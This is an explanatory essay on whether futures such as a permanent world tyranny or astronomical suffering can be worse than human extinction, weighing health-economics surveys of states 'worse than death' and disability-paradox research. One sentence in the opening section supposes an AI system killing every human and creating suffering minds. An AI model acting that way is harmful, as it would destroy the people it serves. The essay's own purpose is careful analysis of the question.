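# How reliable are judgments that some survivable futures are worse than extinction?

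## The claim that some futures are worse than extinction

Researchers who study threats to humanity's long-run future have mostly treated human extinction as the outcome to avoid above all others. Some think humanity could survive into a future worse than extinction. The usual examples are a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow and a civilisation that creates vast numbers of suffering minds, perhaps many of them inside computers.

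Judgments that some futures are worse than extinction may be unreliable because they concern lives that nobody has lived yet. Healthy people often rate severe disability as worse than death, while many people who live with severe disabilities report good lives. The first group are outsiders, who judge a condition they haven't lived with, and the second group are residents. Everyone alive today is an outsider to the far future. If outsiders misjudge paralysis, they may also misjudge a future tyranny, and the effort now going into preventing terrible futures might do more good if it went into preventing extinction.

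### Extinction and existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition covers futures in which people survive. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorts existential risks into four classes. The first is extinction. In the second, humanity stagnates permanently before reaching technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. In the third, humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. In the fourth, it reaches maturity in good shape but then ruins its prospects.

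Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its species. If our descendants re-engineer themselves until they no longer count as *Homo sapiens*, humanity in this sense has not died out, and the change might even be a very good one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the disappearance of a biological species from the destruction of its future potential. A survivable future, then, is any long-run future in which humanity or its successors continue to exist, however good or bad their lives are. Extinction means that neither remains.

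An AI system that killed every human might keep running and create minds that suffer, so human extinction would not necessarily end suffering. People who call a future "worse than extinction" are usually comparing it with extinction as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it, where all experience ends.

Bostrom thinks extinction is bad mostly because of what would be lost. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was much greater than the difference between the first and second, because only the third prevents all later history. Bostrom rates permanent stagnation and the other survivable failures as comparably serious to extinction because they too forfeit nearly all of what could have been. But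 a future that merely falls short of its potential is still worth something, and survival is worse than extinction only if the future is worth less than nothing.

### Suffering risks

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth. The definition doesn't specify how much happiness exists alongside the suffering, so a future with that much suffering isn't necessarily worse than extinction.

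The standard example comes from *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on s-risks. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. The event is an s-risk because it creates more misery than has ever existed on Earth. But happy beings still outnumber unhappy ones ten billion to one, and Althaus and Gloor do not count the event as an existential risk, except perhaps in a weak sense.

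The comparison with extinction depends on what Althaus and Gloor call a normative exchange rate: how much happiness it takes, on a given person's values, to make up for a given amount of suffering. Set the value of extinction at zero, since it leaves nobody to fare well or badly. If a future contains happiness *H* and suffering *S*, and each unit of suffering needs *k* units of happiness to balance it, the future is worth

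*V* = *H* − *kS*

and it is worse than extinction only if *kS* is greater than *H*. With equally intense lives on both sides, the example above falls below zero only for someone whose *k* is more than ten billion.

Other cases are closer. In a talk published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel described a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. On the simple formula, that universe is better than extinction for anyone whose *k* is under three, and many people would accept it on those terms. Daniel spoke for the same research group when it was called the Foundational Research Institute. It was committed to suffering-focused views, which give preventing suffering extra or even absolute weight over creating happiness. If the weight is absolute, no finite *k* is high enough to represent it, and the happiness in three quarters of the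 universe cannot outweigh the suffering in the rest.

People don't always use the term "s-risk" as it is defined. *S-risks*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that people who talk about s-risks often mean outcomes worse than human extinction. This difference in meaning considerably affects how likely an s-risk seems. 80,000 Hours thinks it very likely that the future will contain some suffering, potentially far more than there has been so far, because many more individuals may exist. It guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction itself.

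### Who has made the claim

Two groups of writers have said that some futures would be worse than extinction. One tends to worry about suffering in general, including that of animals and artificial minds, and the other about people living under a permanent tyranny.

Althaus and Gloor belong to the first. They credit Brian Tomasik, who wrote about astronomical future suffering in 2013, with essentially coining the term s-risk. They objected that Bostrom's definition of existential risk puts vast suffering and mere extinction in one category. Many value systems, they wrote, would agree that "extinction is not the worst possible outcome". They compared work against extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. A few tickets lead to something like utopia, others to a mixed world, and the worst to unprecedented suffering. On their account, buying more tickets is a good idea only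 if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than the ratio one thinks is needed for happiness to outweigh suffering.

This position is more moderate than it may sound. Althaus and Gloor thought the expected ratio of happiness to suffering was greater than one, and plausibly well above it, if one weighs extreme happiness and extreme suffering equally. They disputed estimates like a million to one, which they had heard from prominent members of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources). They also urged people who work on s-risks to cooperate with those who work on extinction risks.

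Daniel opened his talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. In it, an operator breaks the will of an uploaded human mind by speeding up her clock, so that she lives through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel said the story was not itself an s-risk, but something like it multiplied across a huge population would be. According to Daniel, existential risks include outcomes "even worse than extinction" in two respects. These outcomes could affect all sentient life in the universe, whereas extinction affects only the future generations of humans or their successors. They would also add things that are bad in themselves, besides removing everything of value.

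He told the audience it would be a mistake to argue that, because s-risks are the worst risks, preventing them is the best thing to do. That also depends on how probable a risk is, how much anyone can do about it and how many people already work on it.

The best-known statement about tyranny appeared the same year in *Existential Risk* (2017), a Global Priorities Project policy report funded by Finland's foreign ministry. In a short section on global totalitarianism, Sebastian Farquhar, John Halstead and four co-authors argued that past totalitarian states were short-lived chiefly because they handled succession badly and faced competition from freer and more successful states. A regime that ruled the world would have no outside competitors, and better surveillance could help it keep control. They wrote that a long future under a particularly brutal state of this kind "could arguably be worse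 than complete extinction", but they made this claim in a single hedged sentence and gave no argument about the quality of life under such a state.

*The grim fate that could be 'worse than extinction'* (Di Minardi, 2020) brought that sentence to the BBC's readers as part of a discussion of a "world in chains", in which a group or government gains world-dominating power through technology and nothing stands in its way. The article's reasoning is that a future with negative value is worse than one with no value at all. 80,000 Hours names a perpetual totalitarian dictatorship, with people suffering indefinitely, as one possible outcome worse than extinction, and adds that s-risk researchers often worry about things worse still. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a regime that lasts for centuries or millennia and calls it "a fate as bad (or even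 worse) than extinction", partly because of the violence and surveillance and partly because nobody could hope for anything better.

People can care about the quality of surviving futures without making any of these claims. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, for instance, argues for shaping the values, institutions and distributions of power that might become fixed during the coming century, alongside work against existential catastrophe. That argument could hold even if every survivable future were better than extinction.

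### Three different judgments

"Worse than extinction" sounds like "worse than death" on a larger scale, and writers sometimes switch between the two without comment. LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a reference page on a discussion site, defines "hyperexistential risk" as the risk of "fates worse than death" on an astronomical scale. Phrases like this can express any of three judgments.

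The first claim, *I would rather die than live like that*, expresses a preference about the speaker's own life. An outsider who says it is predicting what the condition would be like, and may also be expressing a concern for dignity or a wish not to burden a family. Someone already living that way can also say it, speaking from experience.

The second judgment, *that life is bad for the person living it*, is about someone's wellbeing, which the speaker's preferences do not settle. A climber may sincerely say that she would rather die than be paralysed, and still be wrong to think that paralysed people have bad lives. The judgment can mean either that a life is not worth continuing or that it is not worth starting. A life is worth continuing if the person gains by living on, and worth starting if it is good that such a life begins. Someone already alive has friends and unfinished plans, which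 may be reason enough to continue a life that one would hesitate to start. Both versions assume a neutral point, a level of wellbeing at which living is neither better nor worse for someone than not living.

The third judgment, *it would be better if no one existed*, concerns a whole world. Making it requires adding up the good and bad in everyone's lives and deciding whether it is a loss if happy people never come to exist. These questions belong to population axiology, the theory of how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen uses this theory to ask whether a world without us would be worse. The third judgment does not follow from the second. One wretched life in a thriving world is bad for the person who lives it, but it is no reason to prefer that no one existed. Conversely,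 someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture might prefer an empty world to one where almost every life is good.

All three comparisons appear within a few lines of Daniel's talk. He says that being tortured for the rest of one's life, with no escape, is arguably worse than dying in a car crash, which compares living on with dying. He then says that hens in battery cages have lives so bad that it is better not to bring them into existence, which is about starting a life. Next he turns to outcomes worse than extinction. These claims may all be true, but evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the next.

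The ranking of death against disability isn't fixed in this literature either. Farquhar and colleagues, who thought a brutal world state arguably worse than extinction, gave no sign of thinking paralysis worse than dying. Their chart of risks by severity, adapted from Bostrom, puts paralysis after a car crash one step below death.

### The argument from outsiders' mistakes

The economist Robin Hanson came close to basing an argument about the future on the gap between outsiders' and residents' judgments. He was writing about a possible economy of emulations (copies of human brains that run on computers), a prospect many readers found repellent. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post from early 2015, he pointed out that foragers used to despise farmers' ways, and farmers used to despise the ways of industrial society. He advised people to look at the new era "from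 the point of view of its typical residents" before rejecting it. If they still wanted to disown their descendants, he could not confidently say they were wrong.

Hanson was asking for a careful look. A stronger argument adds that outsiders err in a predictable direction, and draws a conclusion about priorities. What follows is a reconstruction, with its first steps taken from research on disability and its last from the debate about the long-run future:

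1. Outsiders rate some severely constrained lives as worse than death.
2. Most residents of those lives do not.
3. So outsiders' judgments of such lives are biased towards misery.
4. People judge feared futures from outside in the same way.
5. So we should discount those judgments, and suffering risks should lose priority to extinction.

The first two steps are empirical. Locked-in syndrome, which leaves a person fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, is often cited as evidence for the second. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Locked-in syndrome* (2022) reports that most studies have found a majority of patients relatively happy, though the samples are small. Step 3 attributes the disagreement to an error by the outsiders, and so treats the residents' reports as more reliable. Step 4 is an analogy between a medical condition and a whole future. Step 5 makes two claims, about how much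 to trust a judgment and where to put effort.

An example with invented numbers shows how the second claim is meant to follow from the first. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival brings a 90 per cent chance of a good future worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of a tyranny worth −90. Survival is then worth 9 − 9 = 0 on average, no better than extinction, while turning a tyranny into a good future would gain 100. Now suppose the outsiders were too pessimistic, and life under the tyranny would be slightly above the neutral point, at +2. Survival is then worth 9.2 on average, while turning the tyranny into a good future would gain only 8, so preventing extinction takes priority if the two are equally easy to achieve.

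## How surveys find the point at which life is rated worse than death

The evidence that outsiders rate some severely constrained lives as worse than death comes mainly from health economics, as a by-product of comparing treatments. To compare a drug that lengthens life with one that relieves pain, health economists needed to put length and quality of life on one scale. They usually use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which they calculate by multiplying the time someone spends in a state of health by a number for how good that state is. Full health counts as 1 and being dead as 0.

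*Drop Dead* (2020), a research paper from the Office of Health Economics, explains that the two anchors are a convention. Because death is set at zero, any state that people would rather die than live in must have a negative value. Two years in a state valued at −0.2 come to −0.4 QALYs, so a treatment that kept someone alive in that state for two years would count as harmful.

Many of these numbers come from a questionnaire called EQ-5D, which describes health in five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three levels of severity for each dimension, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible states. The newer one has five levels, which gives 3,125. Researchers ask members of the public, most of whom have not experienced the severe states, to value a selection of the states. They then use the answers to estimate a "value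 set", a formula that gives every state a number.

### The time trade-off

The standard way to value a state is the time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to imagine ten years in the state followed by death, offers a shorter life in full health instead, and varies its length until the person can't choose between the two. If ten years in the state are as good as *x* healthy years, the state's value is

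*v* = *x*/10

Someone who would accept seven healthy years in place of ten years with bad arthritis values the arthritis at 0.7.

This task can't produce a number below zero, because nobody can offer a healthy life shorter than no life at all. So when a respondent would rather die at once than spend ten years in the state, the interviewer changes the choice. One option is now to die immediately. The other is to spend 10 − *x* years in the state and then *x* years in full health. The healthy years work as compensation, and the interviewer adjusts them until the respondent is indifferent. Immediate death is worth 0, so at that point

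(10 − *x*)*v* + *x* = 0, which gives *v* = −*x*/(10 − *x*)

Suppose it takes six healthy years to make up for four years in the state. Then *v* = −6/4 = −1.5, and each year in the state cancels out a year and a half of good health.

Values calculated this way can be very large negative numbers. Someone who would accept at most three months in the state, followed by nine and three-quarter healthy years, values it at −39. That one answer would cancel out the answers of 39 people who rated the state as good as full health. To keep a few respondents from dominating the average, researchers rescaled the negative answers to −*x*/10, where *x* is the number of healthy years. Six healthy years then give −0.6 instead of −1.5, and no value falls below −1.

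Rescaling a negative value keeps its sign, so the figure still shows that the respondent rated the state worse than death. But it no longer shows how much good they would want in return for the bad, which anyone weighing the happiness in a whole future against the suffering needs to know. For example, four years at −0.6 followed by six healthy years at 1 add up to +3.6, although the respondent said this combination was no better than dying now. Critics of the original UK value set also doubted that positive and negative values were comparable when they came from different tasks, as Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) note in *EQ-5D population norms for England*.

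The lead-time trade-off avoids the switch by giving everyone some healthy years to trade away. The respondent compares *t* healthy years, followed by death, with ten healthy years and then ten years in the state. At the point of indifference *t* = 10 + 10*v*, so

*v* = (*t* − 10)/10

An answer of 17 years gives a value of 0.7. An answer of 4 years gives −0.6, meaning the respondent would give up six of the ten healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones.

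That −0.6 is a different judgment from the rescaled −0.6 above. The earlier respondent, for whom a year in the state cancelled a year and a half of health, would want to give up fifteen healthy years but has only ten, so the method would record −1. Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2020) used a variant with the healthy years at the end. They point out in *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors* that the lowest possible value depends on how much extra healthy time the researchers provide. People also trade away more time when they have more of it. Most recent EQ-5D studies use a "composite" method, with the original ten-year task for states better than death and the lead-time task for states worse than death.

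### Three value sets for Britain

The first UK value set came from interviews in the 1990s. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018) describe the method in *People in states worse than dead*, a study of how older Swedes in such states saw their own lives. Of the 3,395 people who took part, 2,997 gave complete answers. Each person valued 13 states, and together they covered 45 of the 243 states. The researchers used a model to estimate values for the other 198. About a third of the 243 states had values below zero.

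*Valuing health-related quality of life* reported the first five-level set for England, in which only 5.1 per cent of the 3,125 states were valued as worse than dead. The worst possible state scored −0.285, compared with −0.594 in the earlier set.

The methods differed in several ways, so the lower share does not show that people had become much less gloomy about severe illness. Bernfort and colleagues suggest that the older task may have led respondents to rate more states as worse than death than was reasonable. The lists of states also differed. At least one dimension is at its worst level in 211 of the 243 states (87 per cent) on the three-level list, but in only 67 per cent of those on the five-level list, which has more mild levels to combine. The formula for the three-level values subtracted an extra amount whenever any dimension was at its worst. The wording also changed from the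 old questionnaire, where the lowest level of mobility was being confined to bed.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments are good value for the health service, never recommended the English set. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) cites concerns raised in an independent review about the set's data and modelling. Cheng and colleagues say these concerns arose mainly from how some interviews were conducted and how logically inconsistent answers were handled, and that the criticisms are still contested.

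NICE wanted a new study, which Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and six co-authors reported in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026). In interviews, 1,200 adults valued 102 health states with the composite method. Each person valued ten of the states, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary of the research. NICE has used the new value set as its standard for adults since 27 August 2026.

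| Value set | Respondents | Value of the worst state | Adults in England below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, three levels (1990s) | 3,395 | −0.594 | 1.5% |
| England, five levels (2018) | 996 | −0.285 | 0.7% |
| UK, five levels (2026) | 1,200 | −0.567 | 1.2% |

The worst state's value is now almost as low as it was in the 1990s, and about twice as far below zero as in the English set. Both the English study and the new one used the composite method, so the English figures are weak evidence that better methods bring the values of the worst states close to that of death.

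The last column of the table, from Cheng and colleagues, shows how few people live in states with negative values. The first figure comes from a 2014 health survey, and the other two come from scoring the same 2017 answers with two different value sets. Changing the value set changes whether some people's states are rated worse than death, even though their health is the same. Both surveys covered only private households, so they missed people in care homes. Even among those who called their own health "very bad", the average score on the new value set was 0.243, above the 0 assigned to death.

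A negative value is an average, so it doesn't mean that most people would rather be dead. If seven people out of ten would choose to live in a state and value it at 0.3, and the other three value it at −1, the average is −0.09 and the state is rated "worse than dead".

### How many people choose death

Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *A new method for valuing health*, studied the point at which individuals rate life as worse than death. They objected that standard interviews assume people already have settled preferences about states they have never lived in. They argued that respondents probably form their preferences during the interview, from brief and abstract descriptions, so small differences in the task can change the answer.

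Interviewers visited 76 people at home in the south of England, showed them charts of their answers and encouraged them to change their minds. In one task, the interviewers first asked whether respondents would rather die now or live for ten years in the worst state on the questionnaire, with extreme problems in all five dimensions.

Eighteen of the 76 (23.7 per cent) chose to live, and the interviewers asked them whether they could think of any health problem so bad that they would rather die now than live with it for ten years. Fourteen could not, and the other four described conditions associated with locked-in syndrome, cancer and vegetative states.

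So the first step of the argument is true of about three quarters of this small sample. The rest did not rate even the worst state as worse than death, and most of them couldn't imagine one that was. Two people chose death every time. One of them turned down ten years with moderate pain and moderate problems with self-care and usual activities, but no problems with mobility or mood. It is hard to believe that many people would really rather die than live like that. Devlin and colleagues left this person out of their average because the answers implied a value of −31 for the worst state.

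Shah and colleagues later asked 299 British adults to judge the worst state in several ways. In a time trade-off, 22.7 per cent put it above death. In a direct choice, 23.1 per cent preferred ten years in the state to dying now. When respondents rated the state and death separately on a scale from 0 to 100, 36.8 per cent rated the state higher. The first two results are close to each other and to Devlin's figure of a quarter, but only 53.2 per cent of respondents gave consistent answers across the three tasks. The rest put the state above death in at least one task and level with it or below it in another.

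The average value of a state also depends on how researchers count people who always choose life, because their answers show only that they rate the state above zero, not how far above. In the direct-choice task, Shah and colleagues found an average of −1.076 for the worst state when they left these people out and −0.828 when they counted each of them as zero. The median was −0.497.

This time, just over half of those who were willing to live in the worst state could think of something they would rather die than endure. Most of their descriptions were of vegetative states or severe brain damage. People in a vegetative state are thought to have little or no awareness, so someone who calls that state worse than death probably doesn't mean that it involves great suffering. It is therefore risky to treat answers about states worse than death as estimates of suffering.

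People also answer differently when the life is someone else's. Asked to imagine a ten-year-old child in the worst state, 32.8 per cent of the same respondents chose ten years of life over immediate death, compared with 23.1 per cent when the life was their own. In the time trade-off, 41.8 per cent rated the state better than death for the child, compared with 22.7 per cent for themselves. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since the child's questionnaire uses "a lot of problems" where the adult one uses "unable to". But people may also be reluctant to cut short a child's life, whatever they think of its quality.

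Gandhi, Thumboo and colleagues (2014) found in *How is the most severe health state being valued* that 74 per cent of 1,015 people in Singapore rated the worst EQ-5D health state below death. The survey cards called this state "all-worst". Respondents who rated it below death scored it 15.8 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than its description would predict. An otherwise identical state with moderate instead of extreme pain scored about 25 points higher.

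Gandhi and colleagues thought people might have reacted to the label instead of the description. The study had no comparison group that saw the same state without the label, so it can't show whether they did. The procedure could also have widened the gap. People who thought the state worse than death had to place it at zero before they scored anything else, and some may have been reluctant to put other states near the bottom of the scale.

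### The same state in different circumstances

An EQ-5D description leaves out how long someone has to live and whether anyone is there to help. Kinchin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added those details in *Does context matter?*. They asked 5,371 adults in Australia, Ireland and the UK to make 20 choices, each among two health states and immediate death. Ten choices came without context. For the other ten, respondents had to imagine having a terminal illness, with either three months or two years to live and either adequate or limited support.

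The researchers used the choices to estimate how many of the 3,125 health states people would rate worse than death. When the scenario specified three months to live and limited support, the proportion roughly doubled in the UK and Australia and nearly tripled in Ireland.

| Country | No context | Three months to live, limited support |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 15.5% | 32.5% |
| Ireland | 5.3% | 14.7% |
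| UK | 12.2% | 24.6% |

These percentages are shares of states, not of people. The UK baseline of 12.2 per cent is more than twice the 5.1 per cent in the English value set, which covers the same list of states.

Kinchin and colleagues found that the context did not consistently change how much respondents minded being unable to walk or being in pain, but it did change how they valued death. Someone who would die in three months anyway loses less by dying now, so more states are rated worse than death. In Ireland, however, the change in the value of death in the three-month scenario was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069), although the change in the scenario with two years to live and limited support was.

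Whether someone rates a condition "worse than death" therefore depends partly on how they see death and what it would take from them. A healthy thirty-year-old with young children and a patient in the last weeks of a long illness could agree about how bad a condition is and still disagree about whether death would be worse.

People who are ill give similar answers to the healthy public in some respects. For *States Worse Than Death Among Hospitalized Patients With Serious Illnesses* (2016), Rubin, Buehler and Halpern asked 180 inpatients at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital to compare various conditions with death. Most rated bladder and bowel incontinence, depending on a breathing machine, and being unable to get out of bed as equal to death or worse.

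These patients knew more about illness than a random member of the public, which makes their answers harder to dismiss. But people with heart failure or cancer don't necessarily know what living on a ventilator is like, so they were still predicting for many of the conditions on the list. The combined figure for "equal to or worse than death" also includes people who thought a condition was about as bad as death.

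In nearly all of these studies, people were thinking about their own lives. The Office of Health Economics' *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* warns against treating such answers as views about what society should do. When researchers ask how a health service should spend its money on people near the end of life, many respondents put improving quality of life ahead of extending it. Yet the new value set, which is based on personal choices, tends to favour treatments that extend life. If personal and public questions can lead to different priorities within one health service, an answer about one's own death is weak evidence of what someone thinks about the survival of humanity.

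### The neutral point on a scale from 0 to 10

Wellbeing researchers try to locate the neutral point on a life satisfaction scale, rather than describing an illness to respondents. Their results depend heavily on what they ask.

In *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues (2023) report a small online pilot that the Happier Lives Institute ran in the UK. They asked 128 people how they would rate their lives, from 0 (extremely dissatisfied) to 10 (extremely satisfied), if they were equally satisfied and dissatisfied with them. The average was 5.30, and 69.5 per cent answered exactly 5. They also asked 79 of these people at what level life would stop being worth living for them, leaving aside any effect on other people. The average was 1.26, with 48.1 per cent answering 0 and 21.5 per cent answering 1.

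These people could imagine being thoroughly dissatisfied with their lives and still wanting to go on living, which isn't necessarily a contradiction. As Samuelsson and colleagues point out, they may care about things that a question about satisfaction doesn't measure, and expect to be happy even in a life that disappoints them. They may also have imagined a temporary dissatisfaction instead of a permanent one, or forgotten to leave their families out of the judgment. Some may simply have felt it was wrong to call a life not worth living.

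The many zeros are hard to interpret. Because the scale stops at 0, people could not say that life would have to be even worse than that before they would prefer death. Most of those who answered the second question put the threshold at 0 or 1, but none of the 128 respondents rated their own life that low. They were therefore judging lives they were not living, just as people who value EQ-5D states do.

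*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight estimates from the pilot and other surveys, several of them unpublished.

| What the question was about | Average, 0–10 | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| The point at which life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya |
| When life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79, UK |
| Trading length of life against quality | 2.00 | 75, UK |
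| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| Preferring to be alive rather than dead | 2.49 | 35, probably UK |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| Balance of satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128, UK |
| Minimum acceptable level for an extra year | 6.05 | 101, probably UK |

The eight average 2.82, or 2.58 if larger samples count for more. Dupret and Plant want people to cite the whole collection instead of the single figure of 2.00, which British government guidance uses and which comes from a paper that isn't available anywhere. That seems sensible, but the average is not much use because it mixes questions about death with one about the middle of a scale and another about minimum standards. Without the last two rows, it drops to 1.87. In the weighted version, the two policy questions supply 88 per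 cent of the weight.

The figure of 6.05 is particularly hard to accept as a neutral point. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 6.94 in 2020, so many ordinary British lives would fall below neutral. The figure makes more sense as a standard that people think a life ought to meet.

The two policy questions come closest to separating a life worth continuing from a life worth starting, since one is about dying and the other about not existing. The answers, 2.39 and 2.54, are nearly the same. People may see little difference between the two, or they may have missed the distinction, which is a strange one to find in a survey. Both questions also used a scale that mixes several ideas of wellbeing.

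These differences greatly affect the estimated benefit of saving a life. Leaving aside discounting and the grief of relatives, that benefit is the person's level of wellbeing minus the neutral point, multiplied by the number of extra years. Dupret and Plant give the example of someone who would live for another 30 years at 7 out of 10. Saving that person's life is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 points if the neutral point is 5, and 150 points if it is 2. The lowest estimate in the table would give 193 points, and the highest would give 28.5.

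The neutral point can even determine whether extra years count as a gain or a loss. For someone living at 4 out of 10, thirty more years are worth +60 points if the neutral point is 2 and −30 if it is 5. By the same arithmetic, a future in which everyone lived at 4 would be better than an empty one or worse, depending only on the neutral point.

Theory doesn't settle where the line should go either. Putting it at 5 makes some sense, because someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied might seem to be doing neither well nor badly. But many people around the world report less than 5, so a line at 5 would imply that extending their lives harms them. Putting it at 0 implies that no life can be bad for the person living it, even one of constant agony. A point in between avoids both problems, but there is little reason to choose any particular number.

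Dupret and Plant suggest that how to set the neutral point depends on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is happiness, a life is worth continuing when it is happy on balance, whatever the person thinks about it. If it is satisfaction with one's life, people may be entitled to set their own neutral points. Both views could fit the same survey results, since a satisfaction score of 2 might be roughly where people expect their happiness and unhappiness to cancel out.

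Another approach, which doesn't mention death, is to ask people whether they would skip what they are doing at that moment if they could do so with no downside. *What We Owe the Future* (2022), by the philosopher William MacAskill, reports research by the psychologists Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene in which people would, on average, have skipped around 40 per cent of their day.

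That is less bleak than it sounds, because skipping a commute removes only the commute, while dying removes everything that would have come afterwards. Someone can want to skip every commute, queue and dull meeting without wanting to be dead. The skipping question does have one advantage over the time trade-off, which is that people answer it about an experience they are having at the time.

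## What people living under severe constraint report

The second step of the argument is that most people who live in the conditions outsiders dread don't think they would be better off dead. Researchers have seldom asked them this directly. They usually ask people with severe disabilities how good their lives are, then compare the answers with what healthy people expect.

### The disability paradox

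In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) asked why many people with serious, lasting disabilities report a good life when most observers would find that life undesirable. They interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54.3 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. "Disability paradox" has since become the usual name for this mismatch.

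Nearly half of these people did not call their quality of life good. This doesn't put them below the neutral point, because someone can think her life mediocre without wishing to be dead. Albrecht and Devlieger thought contented and discontented people differed mainly in whether they had found a balance between body, mind and spirit, and whether they got on well with the people around them. The more negative respondents often mentioned pain and fatigue, according to *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease*, a later article on the good things patients find in illness.

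*A Matter of Taste*, a study of people who live with a feeding tube, disputes the idea that people judge their quality of life by weighing the good against the bad. It argues that they take a question about "quality" as a question about what is good, so they mention the good things they still have and treat the disability as a fact of life. On its account, they don't weigh pain or exhaustion against those good things, because pain and exhaustion stop them from having good experiences at all. If that is right, the answer "good" is better evidence that someone has things to enjoy than that the good in their life outweighs the bad.

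Others doubt that there is any paradox to explain. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, a study of Australians with disabilities, mentions Koch's suggestion that money, support from other people and ways of coping could account for the good reports. It also cites research in which people's wellbeing fell after they became disabled, in some cases over the long term. People can report a good quality of life even after such a fall. Someone who drops from 8 to 6 out of 10 has lost a great deal, but still has a life worth continuing on most estimates of the neutral point.

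People living with a severe disability can rate their quality of life much higher than outsiders think they would in the same condition. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999) cites a 1994 survey in which 86 per cent of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17 per cent of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians thought they would say the same if they became quadriplegic. Gill's list comes from Not Dead Yet, a disability group that campaigns against assisted suicide, so it isn't a neutral selection of the evidence. Still, both groups in this survey judged the same condition against the same standard, which is unusual in this literature.

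### A happy majority in France

Locked-in syndrome is a harder test. It came up in the valuation interviews as something people would rather die than endure. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association and got usable answers from 65 people, who had been locked in for a median of eight years after a brainstem stroke. They classed 47 (72 per cent) as happy and 18 (28 per cent) as unhappy.

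Many of these patients had recovered more than people commonly expect with the syndrome. About half had regained some speech, and 70 per cent could move a limb to some extent. But half of the sample reported severe restrictions in returning to normal life, and only 21 per cent spent most of the day on things they considered important.

The 72 per cent figure comes from an unusual scale, on which each patient compares the present with their own past. On this scale, +5 is the best period of their life before the paralysis and −5 is the worst period they have ever known. The happy group had a median score of +3 and the unhappy group −4. Bruno and colleagues chose this scale because patients might otherwise rate themselves against other patients, or "given the circumstances", and seem better off than they are.

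The drawback is that the same score can describe very different lives. Suppose we could rate everyone's life from 0 to 10, and that a patient's life has ranged from *w* at its worst to *b* at its best. If the steps on the patient's own scale are even, a score of *s* corresponds to

*w* + (*s* + 5)(*b* − *w*)/10

For someone whose life has ranged from 4 to 9 out of 10, a score of −4 corresponds to 4.5. For someone whose life has ranged from 0 to 6, it corresponds to 0.6. If the neutral point is 2, the first person is unhappy but has a life worth continuing, while the second person's life is below the neutral point. Zero marks the halfway point between someone's best and worst times and has no particular connection with the neutral point, though Bruno and colleagues counted it as happy.

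The scale may also make patients look worse off than they are. People with paraplegia tend to remember their earlier lives as happier than other people remember theirs, and if locked-in patients do the same, they are rating their present lives against a past they remember as better than it was.

The answers about death are harder to interpret. Only four of the 59 people who answered the question (7 per cent) said they wanted euthanasia, which French law did not allow. But 58 per cent did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Only 14 per cent of the unhappy patients wanted resuscitation, and even among the happy ones only half did.

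Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the patients' reports of happiness harder to interpret. Someone might enjoy life and still feel that a sudden death would be no tragedy, or fear that resuscitation would leave them with brain damage on top of the paralysis. Either way, refusing resuscitation is different from wanting to die now. In an earlier study that Bruno and colleagues cite, four of seven long-term survivors had had suicidal thoughts, yet all seven wanted life-sustaining treatment.

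### The same condition from outside

For *A european survey on attitudes towards pain and end-of-life issues*, Demertzi, Jox and colleagues (2014) asked 3,332 people at conferences in Europe about locked-in syndrome. About half were physicians or other clinicians. When respondents imagined being locked in themselves, 56 per cent of them did not wish to be kept alive.

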